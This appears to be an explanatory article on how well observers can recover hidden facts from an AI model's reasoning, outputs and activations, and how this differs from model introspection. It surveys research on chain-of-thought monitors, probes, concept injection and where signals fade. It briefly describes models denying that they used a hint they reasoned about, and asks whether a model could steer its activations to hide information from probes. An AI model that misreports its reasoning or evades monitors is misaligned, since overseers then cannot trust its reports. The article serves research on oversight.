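# Monitorability of AI systems: which observers can recover hidden information from a model's outputs, and where the signal is lost

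## What does it mean to recover hidden information from a model's outputs?

Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can work out a hidden fact about an AI model from something the model produces. The term is used mostly in discussions of the safety of large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before relying on what a model wrote, a developer would like to know whether it cheated on a test or is about to do damage. The final answer often gives no sign either way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this the "black box" problem in its *Issue Brief* (2026). However, many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers have started to read it.

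*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), gives the example of a multiple-choice question with the added line "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is D." If the model answers D, the hidden fact to recover, called the *target*, is whether the professor's opinion swayed it. The *channel* is whatever the observer reads: the answer, the written reasoning, the model's actions, or the numbers inside the network. The *observer* infers the target from the channel, and could be a person, a small trained classifier, a second language model, or the first model itself. A *monitor* is an observer whose job is to flag one specified property of a model's behaviour.

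Changing any one of these can change whether the target is recoverable. An observer who sees only the letter D learns almost nothing about the professor, because the model might have picked D anyway. If the output includes reasoning that mentions him, the observer can recover the target, at least if they read English. This doesn't require introspection, in which the model examines itself and reports what it finds, because an outside observer may be able to recover information that the model cannot report.

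### From activations to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors from the layer below, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions in the text. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) writes this as h(ℓ) = f(h(ℓ−1)), where h(ℓ) is the output of layer ℓ. The numbers at every stage are the model's *activations*, and the running vector that the layers add to is the *residual stream*.

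After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step as Softmax(LN(h)W), where h is the final vector, LN is a rescaling and W is the matrix that maps vectors to tokens. If "yes" and "no" were the only tokens, with logits of 3 and 1, softmax would give "yes" a probability of 0.88 and "no" 0.12. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities (or simply takes the most likely one), appends it to the text, and runs the network again for the next token. If it picks "yes", the reader sees that word but not its probability of 0.88.

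Repeating this loop a few thousand times produces a document. In reasoning models, the document consists of a *chain of thought* (CoT) followed by an answer or action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives a technical reason to expect the chain of thought to be worth reading. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier systems, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result computed in a late layer can reach an early layer only as a token the model has written. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. This guarantees that some of the reasoning is in the text, but that text may be unintelligible, and the incriminating part of the reasoning may have stayed in the activations.

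People who read a model's "reasoning" do not all read the same thing. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, order the channels by their distance from the computation, starting with the closest: activations, the raw reasoning text, a summary that the provider releases in its place, and the explanation on the user's screen. A summary may drop the hedging and backtracking that a monitor would need, and add coherence that the original lacked. Guan and colleagues instead compare monitors that see only the chain of thought, only actions (tool calls, the responses to them and the final answer), or everything.

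Nobody can read thousands of activations by eye, so researchers usually use a *probe*. They record activations from many runs in which the target is already known, then train a simple classifier, typically just a weighted sum of the numbers, to predict the target from them. If the probe does well on runs it has not seen, the activations hold the target in a fairly accessible form. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) stresses that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model causally uses it.

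A similar warning applies to the *logit lens*, which uses the model's final step to convert an earlier layer's activations into token scores, as if the model had to answer at that point. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may disappear by the last layer because later layers can overwrite it. *PatchLens* (2026) therefore describes the lens as showing what information is present at a layer, not what the model will say.

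### Hits, false alarms and bits

To measure how well an observer does, researchers need cases where they know the truth. Suppose they have 100 transcripts in which the professor's hint swayed the model and 100 in which it did not. If a monitor flags 80 of the first hundred, its *true positive rate* is 0.8. If it also flags 10 of the second hundred, its *false positive rate* is 0.1. The true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate, here 0.9.

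Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute because, if hints swayed only one transcript in a hundred, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Guan and colleagues want to compare models that misbehave at different rates, so they multiply the true positive rate by the true negative rate. The product is 0.72 for the monitor described earlier, zero for one that never flags anything, and 0.25 for a coin flip.

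Many observers produce a score instead of a verdict, so the two rates depend on the chosen threshold. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

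High AUROCs need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues had the open-weight model DeepSeek-14B reread its own analyses of possibly vulnerable code, and trained probes on the activations to detect whether an analysis contained a given step, such as naming the vulnerability. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers that saw only the text did comparably well. Because the reasoning was part of the input on that second pass, the probes may have detected what the model was reading rather than the computation that originally produced its answer.

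These statistics all describe a particular observer, whereas *mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another for an observer with unlimited computation. It is usually measured in bits. A yes-or-no target with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. If the chain of thought points to the right answer nine times out of ten, whichever answer is true, it removes about 0.53 of that bit. If it always points to the right answer, it removes the whole bit, even after someone rewrites it in a fixed cipher from which a human reader would learn nothing. Because of cases like this, researchers also use measures of *usable* information, which count only what a stated class of observers can extract.

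Suppose the target affects the activations, the activations determine the logits, and the text depends on the logits and a random draw independent of the target. Then mutual information with the target can stay the same or decrease at each step from activations to text, but it cannot increase. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves a closely related result for monitoring. For a given prompt, the chain of thought holds no more information about a property of the model's output, such as whether a piece of code games its tests, than it holds about the output itself.

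The limit applies to the amount of information, not to how hard it is to extract. A fact that takes a trained probe to find in the activations may be stated in plain English two steps later. The limit also depends on where the target fact is determined. Whether the hint swayed the model is a fact about the computation behind the answer, but whether the answer is D can depend on a random draw, in which case the earlier activations contain only the odds.

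### Monitorable to whom?

Two definitions of monitorability from 2025 are in current use. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines it as whether a monitor can use the chain of thought to determine if a model is taking dangerous actions. In an earlier paper that year, Emmons similarly described a chain of thought as monitorable "to a reader", human or automated. Guan and colleagues, in a December 2025 paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, define monitorability by how accurately a monitor can predict some chosen property of what an agent does.

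Both definitions describe a relation between some evidence and whoever examines it, but they differ in what is to be detected and from what evidence. Emmons and his co-authors consider only dangerous actions, detected from the chain of thought. The OpenAI group's definition allows any property, including harmless ones such as which theorem a model used to solve a maths problem. It also leaves the type of evidence open, and the group's evaluations would work just as well for a monitor that reads activations. This definition more naturally treats monitorability as a matter of degree, since a prediction can be more or less accurate.

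Guan and colleagues describe monitorability as "two-sided" because it depends on both the model and the monitor. If a model reasons faithfully in French, it is still unmonitorable to a monitor that knows no French. Emmons and colleagues accept this dependence and choose as their observer a human with the language and expertise of the user who asked the question. They regard the result as a lower bound because an AI monitor might follow reasoning that a person can't.

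Definitions of monitorability can still leave the observer unspecified. The introduction to *Monitoring Monitorability* words its definition slightly differently, as the degree to which "we" can identify aspects of a model's actions, without specifying who "we" are. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) quotes this version. Two other papers that build on Guan's work, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) and *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), include a monitor in their definitions. Li and colleagues are stricter than any of these. They count a behaviour as monitorable "for a given class of monitors", and only if a monitor in that class beats a baseline on held-out cases.

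Computer scientists already used the word "monitorable" in runtime verification, where one program checks another while it runs. In that field, a property is monitorable if at least one correct monitor for it exists, and the definition does not specify which. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) defines a correct monitor as one that never gives a wrong verdict and meets a chosen degree of completeness.

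### Faithful, legible, monitorable

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it describes the reasoning that actually produced the answer, and *legible* if the reader can follow it. A monitor needs a legible chain of thought, but it doesn't need a fully faithful one.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a toy example. A model is given a maths problem too hard for it, along with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". Its chain of thought makes little progress at first, then mentions having seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 and 2. Later it considers what 16 plus 7 is, and the model answers 23. There was no dream, so the text is unfaithful by a strict standard. But a reader who has never seen the clue can still tell that 23 did not come from solving the problem, which is all that a monitor for clue use has to establish.

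METR also tried this on real transcripts. It gave a detector built on OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It still caught about 99% when the clues were so easy that models often didn't mention them. These figures are probably somewhat inflated. METR had prompted the models to use the clues reliably, which it acknowledges may have made them mention the clues more often than usual. The clue-free runs also came from problems that the model could sometimes solve unaided, so the two groups differed in difficulty as well as in the clue. The result still seems strong enough to support the narrower claim that an unfaithful text can reveal the use of a clue.

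Omissions can be as harmless as inventions. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, imagine a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that can multiply 2 by 2 will fill in the missing step. They add that faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure because no one can observe the model's reasoning directly. Researchers who try to measure it use proxies. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests whether the chain of thought helps a second model predict what the first will do on related questions, so its measure of faithfulness also depends on an observer.

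Legibility is also distinct from the other properties. Emmons and colleagues grade it from 0 to 4, and grade *coverage*, whether all the necessary reasoning is present, on a second scale. A chain of thought in the wrong language gets 0 for legibility but can still get 4 for coverage if a translator would find every step in it. A text can also be easy to follow but contain nothing that bears on the model's final output.

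An observer who doesn't know the subject well enough can misjudge even a text that is legible and complete. In the code-security study by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters embedded in a string would make a program write past the end of its memory buffer. The claim is false because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. A jury of three OpenAI models accepted it unanimously, even though they had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Over 59 such cases, the jury's exact accuracy was 42%, below the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct". Two human judges working from the same material agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the jury's kappa with either of them was about 0.15.

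## How does this differ from asking whether the model can introspect?

A developer who wants to know whether the professor's hint swayed a model could ask it. A correct answer isn't necessarily introspection, because the model could have reread its own reasoning and noticed the professor mentioned there, as any other reader could. The answer still counts for monitorability, which depends only on whether some observer gets the target right. Whether it also counts as introspection depends on how the model got it right, and researchers disagree about which ways qualify.

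### Rival definitions

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, offer the most permissive definition of introspection. On their account, a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They call this definition "lightweight" because it doesn't require the link to be direct or private. They defend it by noting that many philosophers and psychologists doubt whether even people know their own minds directly. People may work out their own thoughts much as they work out other people's.

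Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his body temperature caused it, but he hasn't introspected. Song and colleagues therefore require *privileged access*. A process counts as introspection only if it is a more reliable guide to the model's internal states than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation. An outsider who can match the model's reliability only by using more computation, such as by running a heavy probe on its activations, doesn't disqualify the process.

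An earlier study, *Looking Inward* by Felix Binder and colleagues (2024), also compared a model with an outside observer. As Lederman and Mahowald (2026) describe it in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, one model predicts its own behaviour, and a second model, trained on examples of the first one's behaviour, tries to predict the same thing. If the first model does better, it presumably has some information about itself that the examples don't contain.

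*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, sets four conditions for introspection, none of which refers to an outside observer. The model's description of its state must be accurate. It must be *grounded*, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The influence must be *internal*, which rules out a model that infers its state from text it has already written. The model must also have some internal recognition of the state before putting it into words, which Lindsey calls a *metacognitive representation*. This last condition rules out some reports that are accurate and have an internal cause. For example, a researcher might stimulate the neurons that make a model say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next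 word, but the model need not have recognized the state before producing that word.

Comșa and Shanahan, like Lindsey, care about how the model's state leads to its report. Binder's test and Song's definition concern whether the model does better than an outside observer. A model could meet one criterion and fail the other. For example, it might read its state by an internal route and still do no better than an observer with the transcript, because the transcript reveals the answer.

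### Four possible results

In the earlier example of the professor's hint, someone asks the model whether the professor's opinion swayed it, and an outsider who has read the transcript up to that point answers the same question.

If the outsider is right, the target is monitorable, whether or not the model is also right. If both are right, the model's success is no evidence of privileged access. If only the outsider is right, the model's self-reports can mislead. For example, the model might write three sentences about the professor in its reasoning and then deny having used the hint, which would mislead a developer who relied on self-reports but not one who read the reasoning.

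Introspection becomes a serious possibility when the model is right and the outsider is wrong, provided that the model also answers "no" when the hint made no difference. Without that condition, a model that always said "yes" would qualify. In this case the transcript is unmonitorable for this outsider, but a monitor that also reads the model's answer can recover the target to the extent that such answers are reliable. If both the model and the outsider fail, a probe might still find the target in the activations, or the activations may not contain it.

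An outsider's success in recovering the information from the model's outputs is direct evidence for monitorability. It also weakens the case for introspection, because the model had the same text and could have based its report on that alone. This doesn't prove that the model lacks inside access, since it could have both sources of information. If researchers pick a weak outsider, the model will look introspective and its outputs will look less monitorable than they are.

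### When the outsider reads the same text

Sampling temperature is a convenient test case because the experimenter sets it and the model has no direct access to it. The software divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. With the logits of 3 and 1 from the earlier example, "yes" has a probability of 0.98 at temperature 0.5, 0.88 at 1 and 0.73 at 2.

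Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, and it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. These are illustrations, and they did not measure how often the model was right. They count such answers as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. They do not count a case in which Gemini described writing a poem and claimed to have read it aloud several times, because they think the model was probably imitating what human writers say about their work.

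In the elephant case, however, a stranger could reason the same way from the same sentence. Song and colleagues first checked whether the models' reports follow the real temperature. They had two GPT-4-series models and two newer Gemini models write sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (World of Warcraft creatures) at temperatures from 0 to 2. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some for neither. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

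In their second experiment, they asked all four models to judge the temperature of sentences written at 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, given the prompt and the text. The model that wrote a sentence judged its temperature no better than a different model did, and neither did better than guessing. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature, but outside models failed to do so in this experiment.

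The design may have made that failure likely. If a verdict depends on whether the sentence is crazy or factual, and each kind is about as common at low temperatures as at high ones, the verdict will be right about half the time, whoever gives it. The result still counts against privileged access, because a model that could sense its temperature wouldn't need to rely on the sentence's style. It doesn't settle whether an outsider could estimate the temperature from other text, for example several ordinary pages.

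*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives a clearer example of an outside observer matching the model. It re-examines an experiment in which models saw a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. The labels reflected how strongly the model held on to the true fact or adopted the false one. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the network had processed them. The probe matched or beat the models' predictions of their own labels. On one measure for Google's Gemma 3 27B, it scored 57% against the model's 48%. The models may have been consulting their internal states, but the labels could be predicted at least as well without doing so.

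Models have done better at self-prediction. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour more accurately than other models predicted it, although Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks. In such comparisons, the outside model's accuracy indicates how monitorable the behaviour is from past examples, and only the gap between the two models' accuracy supports a claim of privileged access. Singh and colleagues add that Binder's team had fine-tuned the models for the task, and that a model could succeed by simulating its own response to the hypothetical question. An outside model with different weights can't run that simulation, but running it isn't quite the same as inspecting one's own state.

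### Injected concepts

Lindsey avoided the problem of shared text by changing a model's activations without changing the prompt. For each of 50 words, he recorded the activations produced by the request "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector that roughly represents the concept. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to the residual stream as it replied. Another model graded the replies, counting one as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly.

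Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Someone who read only the prompt could not have identified the injected word, because the prompt was the same whichever word Lindsey injected.

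This is a weak alarm. It scores 0.20 on Guan and colleagues' product of the two rates, below the 0.25 a coin flip would score. (The 20% excludes replies that noticed an injection but misidentified it, so the figure for detection alone could be higher.) Still, these alarms carry information, unlike a coin's. A hundred clean trials are compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3%, so showing that the alarms are trustworthy when tampering is rare would take many more trials.

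Some failed self-reports would still have been useful to an outsider. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model in one reply denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The self-report is wrong, but a reader who wonders why the model mentioned the ocean has a good chance of guessing the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" as the model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model tended to say the word was an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations from before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so a reader of the text could not predict the model's answer.

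### Bias towards "yes"

An injection might simply make a model more inclined to agree. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and it did not answer "yes" more often. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a finer-grained test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, by comparing the logits for YES and NO. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for NO, the detection rate for strong injections at the first layer appeared to be 97.3%. However, the injection had shifted the logits towards YES by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

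That rules out yes-or-no detection in this model, but the result doesn't transfer directly to Claude. Llama initially favored "no" by 3.96 logits, so even a shift of 3.19 toward "yes" would on average leave it answering "no". Opus 4.1, by contrast, claimed a detection and then identified the concept. However, Lindsey's control counted answers, which can hide a bias. If the logit for "yes" rises from 10 below that for "no" to 5 below, the probability of a "yes" goes from about 0.005% to 0.7%, and the count would barely change. The obvious next step is to run the logit comparison on Opus, but Singh and colleagues note that researchers outside Anthropic can't directly replicate the experiment on that model.

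Hahami and colleagues also tested Llama with questions it couldn't answer correctly just by favouring "yes". They showed it ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and asked which. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for chance. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Both abilities disappeared when the injection was in later layers. In the first test, the ten sentences stayed the same while the injection moved from one to the next, so someone reading only the text could do no better than chance. This is a fairly strong case of a model recovering information about its activations that an observer can't get from the text alone.

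### Noticing without knowing what

To succeed in Lindsey's experiment, a model had to both notice an injection and identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald measured these two abilities separately in much larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 3.6% to 53.9% of usable replies and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model claimed a detection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Correct identification peaked at 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. When Qwen gave a specific wrong answer, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time.

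If the models were detecting the content of the injection, their wrong guesses should at least have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the models detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what. They think correct answers arise because an injection makes a model more likely to talk about the concept, whether or not it has detected anything. As evidence, they found that correct identification dropped sharply when they stopped the injection before the reply began. In another test, putting the concept word into an earlier turn of the conversation raised Qwen's identification rate by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by at most 11.4.

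On this account, a correctly named concept reaches the reader in much the same way as the stray "ocean" did. The vector pushes the word into the text, which requires no self-knowledge. This would weaken the strongest reading of Lindsey's result, but a monitor could still use the word as a clue.

The detection rates also have problems. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection when the question was about a different model as when it was about Qwen itself. Even at a layer where this bias was low, Qwen said 29% of the time that it detected a feeling of having hands. But at such layers it still reported its own injections more often than it agreed to any of the false claims, so Lederman and Mahowald regard the remaining detection as real introspection. They compare it to an influential theory that people notice something is odd and then make up an explanation.

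The models may also detect more than they report. When a model denied an injection, the logit lens often showed its middle layers favouring "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as in the control trials. An observer with access to those layers could have detected the injection despite the model's denial.

### Is privileged access enough?

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires both privileged access and *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own representations. Privileged access alone is not enough, because everything a language model does depends on its hidden states. A model that labels a film review as positive is reading out an internal representation of sentiment, and nobody calls that introspection. Similarly, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could detect injections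 that no reader of the text would suspect, but it would have no representation of itself. The second requirement is close to Lindsey's fourth condition, for which he acknowledges having only indirect evidence.

Singh and colleagues tested what triggers the detection reports by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a particular concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, with few false positives on ordinary trials, but they also classified many of the obsession trials as injected thoughts. When the models were given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The original reports could therefore reflect sensitivity to anything unusual.

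A system could monitor its own states without knowing whether a prompt or a researcher had altered them. Singh and colleagues accept this, and claim only that success on the original test doesn't establish introspection in the strong sense. Someone who just wants to know whether a model has an injected vector in it doesn't need evidence of second-order computation. The crude size rule would be as useful to them as a self-aware model with the same error rates. The obsession trials do matter to that person, because every strange prompt that gets reported as an injection is a false positive.

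Researchers also disagree about whether models can control their internal states. Lindsey found that a model copying out a sentence represented an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", more strongly when he told it to think about that word than when he told it not to. His instruction named the word, so an outsider would know what to look for. Aoki and colleagues removed that clue by having four models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to maximise a score, without telling them that the score came from a probe on their activations. Any control was small and inconsistent across models and datasets. If this result holds up, it is reassuring for outside observers, because a model that could adjust its activations at will might be able to keep information hidden from a probe.

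### Asking changes the state

Even a self-report with a real internal cause can be a poor measurement. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, in eight open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, the researchers asked it to rate one of the states from 0 to 9, then deleted the question and answer so they couldn't affect later turns. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. This is the kind of causal link Comșa and Shanahan's definition requires.

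The ratings were nevertheless almost unrelated to the model's state before the question. Where the relationship was significant and positive, the probe explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings when Martorell and Bianchi read it during the model's previous reply, and 13.6% when they read it just as the model began to answer the rating question. They also compared the second reading with one taken at the start of the model's next ordinary reply, and found that the rating question had shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it by the same amount, so the shift seems to come from being asked almost anything and to have little to do with feelings.

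Some of the rise to 13.6% may be an artefact, because at that point the probe reads activations that the model is already using to compute its rating. The models were also fairly small, and Martorell and Bianchi used only one wording for each state. But the problem affects self-report in general, because the developer usually wants to know the model's state before the question. An outsider can read the transcript, or run a probe on existing activations, without disturbing that state.

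A fairer comparison would give the model and an outside observer the same evidence. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) include such a comparison in *The Quine Test*. They measured models' preferences on 110 forced choices, such as whether a headline should give a rounded figure or the exact one. They then took a model's choices on 90 other questions and asked for a 500-word description of whoever had made them. The writer was either the same model, which didn't know the choices were its own, or a different model. If models have useful inside knowledge of their preferences, the self-written description should be the better guide.

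Babu and colleagues scored the descriptions by giving them to models as instructions and comparing the resulting choices with those of the model described. A score of 1 means identical choice probabilities. Other models scored 0.747 with the self-written description and 0.739 with the outsider's. When the described model followed them, the scores were 0.781 and 0.771. The advantage of the self-written description, if there is one, is about 0.01.

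This is weaker evidence against inside knowledge than it looks, because neither description improved on the 0.863 that the other models had scored without one. Models' choices on the 90 questions had also been too sensitive to the order of the options, so both writers had poor material. With more stable questions, the described model scored 0.852 with its own description and 0.846 with the outsider's, again almost a tie. Babu and colleagues say they are not testing whether self-reports are accurate or privileged, since an accurate description might still fail to make another model behave the same way.

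Self-descriptions did work when the model was following a written policy. Babu and colleagues gave models a policy of about 150 words, such as one favouring caution and deference to consensus, and had them describe themselves while following it. Those descriptions raised other models' scores by 0.185, nearly as much as the 0.198 from the policy itself. But the information was already in the describing model's prompt, where an outsider could also have read it.

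## Where between the internal state and the words is the signal lost?

Suppose a hidden fact about a model takes one of two values, and the model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.40 under one value and 0.45 under the other. An observer with the logits can tell the two cases apart, because the logit for "yes" is 0.41 below the logit for "no" in the first case and 0.20 below it in the second. An observer who sees only the most likely token sees "no" in both cases and cannot tell them apart.

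If the software draws the token at random, the answer carries very little information about the hidden fact. When both values of the fact are equally common, an observer who guesses that the probability of "yes" is 0.45 after seeing a "yes", and 0.40 after seeing a "no", is right 52.5% of the time. A single answer removes about 0.002 of the one bit of uncertainty, so the observer would have to rerun the prompt many times to tell the two probabilities apart.

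In this example, the hidden bit reaches the logits and disappears when the software picks a token. Other signals fade earlier, inside the network. To find where a signal is lost, researchers try to read the same target at several stages.

### Fading in the last layers

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tracked injected concepts through Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. They adapted Lindsey's injection experiment to make the signal harder to detect. They added the concept vector to layers 21 to 42 only while the model processed an opening exchange, whose wording never changed. Then they removed the vector, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and started its reply with "The answer is". Any difference in the next word had to come from activations the model had stored for the earlier text.

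The injection barely changed the answer. The probability of "yes" averaged 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so anyone reading the replies would have seen "no" practically every time. But the logit lens showed a large difference between the two conditions inside the network. The difference appeared around layer 48, well above the injected layers, and peaked between layers 58 and 62, where the lens probability of "yes" was close to 100% after an injection. The difference then dropped sharply over the last two or three layers.

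More of the signal reached the output when the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer can draw on stored activations, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" then averaged 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. This is a big gain for an observer who reads probabilities, but the average is still below one half, so an observer who sees only the most likely word would read "no" in many of those cases.

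The activations also held information about which concept the researchers had injected. The researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts, such as "truth", "bread" and "programming", and used the logit lens at layer 62 to read its choice. The mutual information between the injected concept and the choice was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, out of a possible 3.17. Some scores for individual concepts overstate how well the model identified the concept. With the document, it chose "programming" for 99.7% of programming injections, but also for 43% of all injections. Like the detection signal, the information about the concept dropped in the last layers.

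The injections moved answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, which counts against a general push towards "yes". But they moved answers to questions the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, so some of the effect may come from the model's uncertainty about the question. The benefit of the document did not carry over to Llama 3.3 70B, where it cut balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because false positives rose to 97%. The fading in the last layers did recur in both larger models the group tried.

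Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't know what causes the fading, because they did not intervene on the last layers to test whether detection would improve. They also accept that a concept can persist in the activations without the model recognising it as an injection.

### A default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a possible cause in a different model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and used a tool called a transcoder to split the computation in later layers into *features*, each of which responds to its own kind of input. They then selected the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "No" just before the model began its answer.

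Many of these *gate* features are most active when there is no injection, and a strong injection makes them less active. Features in the layers just after the injection, which the group calls *evidence carriers*, suppress them. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and each contributes very little.

To test whether the gates matter, the researchers injected a concept but reset the gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the reverse test, they copied the gates' values from injected runs into clean runs, and the model claimed a detection up to 25.1% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a probe or a logit lens can provide, because changing the gates changed the report. Resetting the gates had a smaller effect on naming. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim of detection, the rate at which it named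 the concept fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that noticing and naming are largely separate.

The gates also help explain the misses. The model never detected the concept "Monuments", but the evidence carriers still lowered the main gate's activity in those trials. The signal apparently reached the gate but was too weak to change the answer, much as the shift from 0.40 to 0.45 was too small to change the most likely token.

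Without a default "no", though, a "yes" would be little evidence of an injection. After only the first stage of training, on ordinary text, Gemma claimed a detection in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one, so its reports carried no useful information about the injection. Macar and colleagues traced the change in another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training. False positives first fell to nearly zero, with a moderate rate of real detections, after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

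The default may now be stricter than necessary. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Guan and colleagues' score, which multiplies the detection rate by one minus the false positive rate, improved from 0.11 to 0.59.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider this finding a plausible counterpart to the fading in Qwen, but they have not tested whether gates like these cause it. The features also only approximate what the network computes, and resetting all 200 gates did not reduce detection to zero.

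### From the last vector to the logits

A signal that is present after the last layer can still be missing from the right token's logit. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in its final vector by the matching number in that token's row of an output matrix, then adds up the products. For the signal to reach the right logit, training has to shape those rows as well as the layers below.

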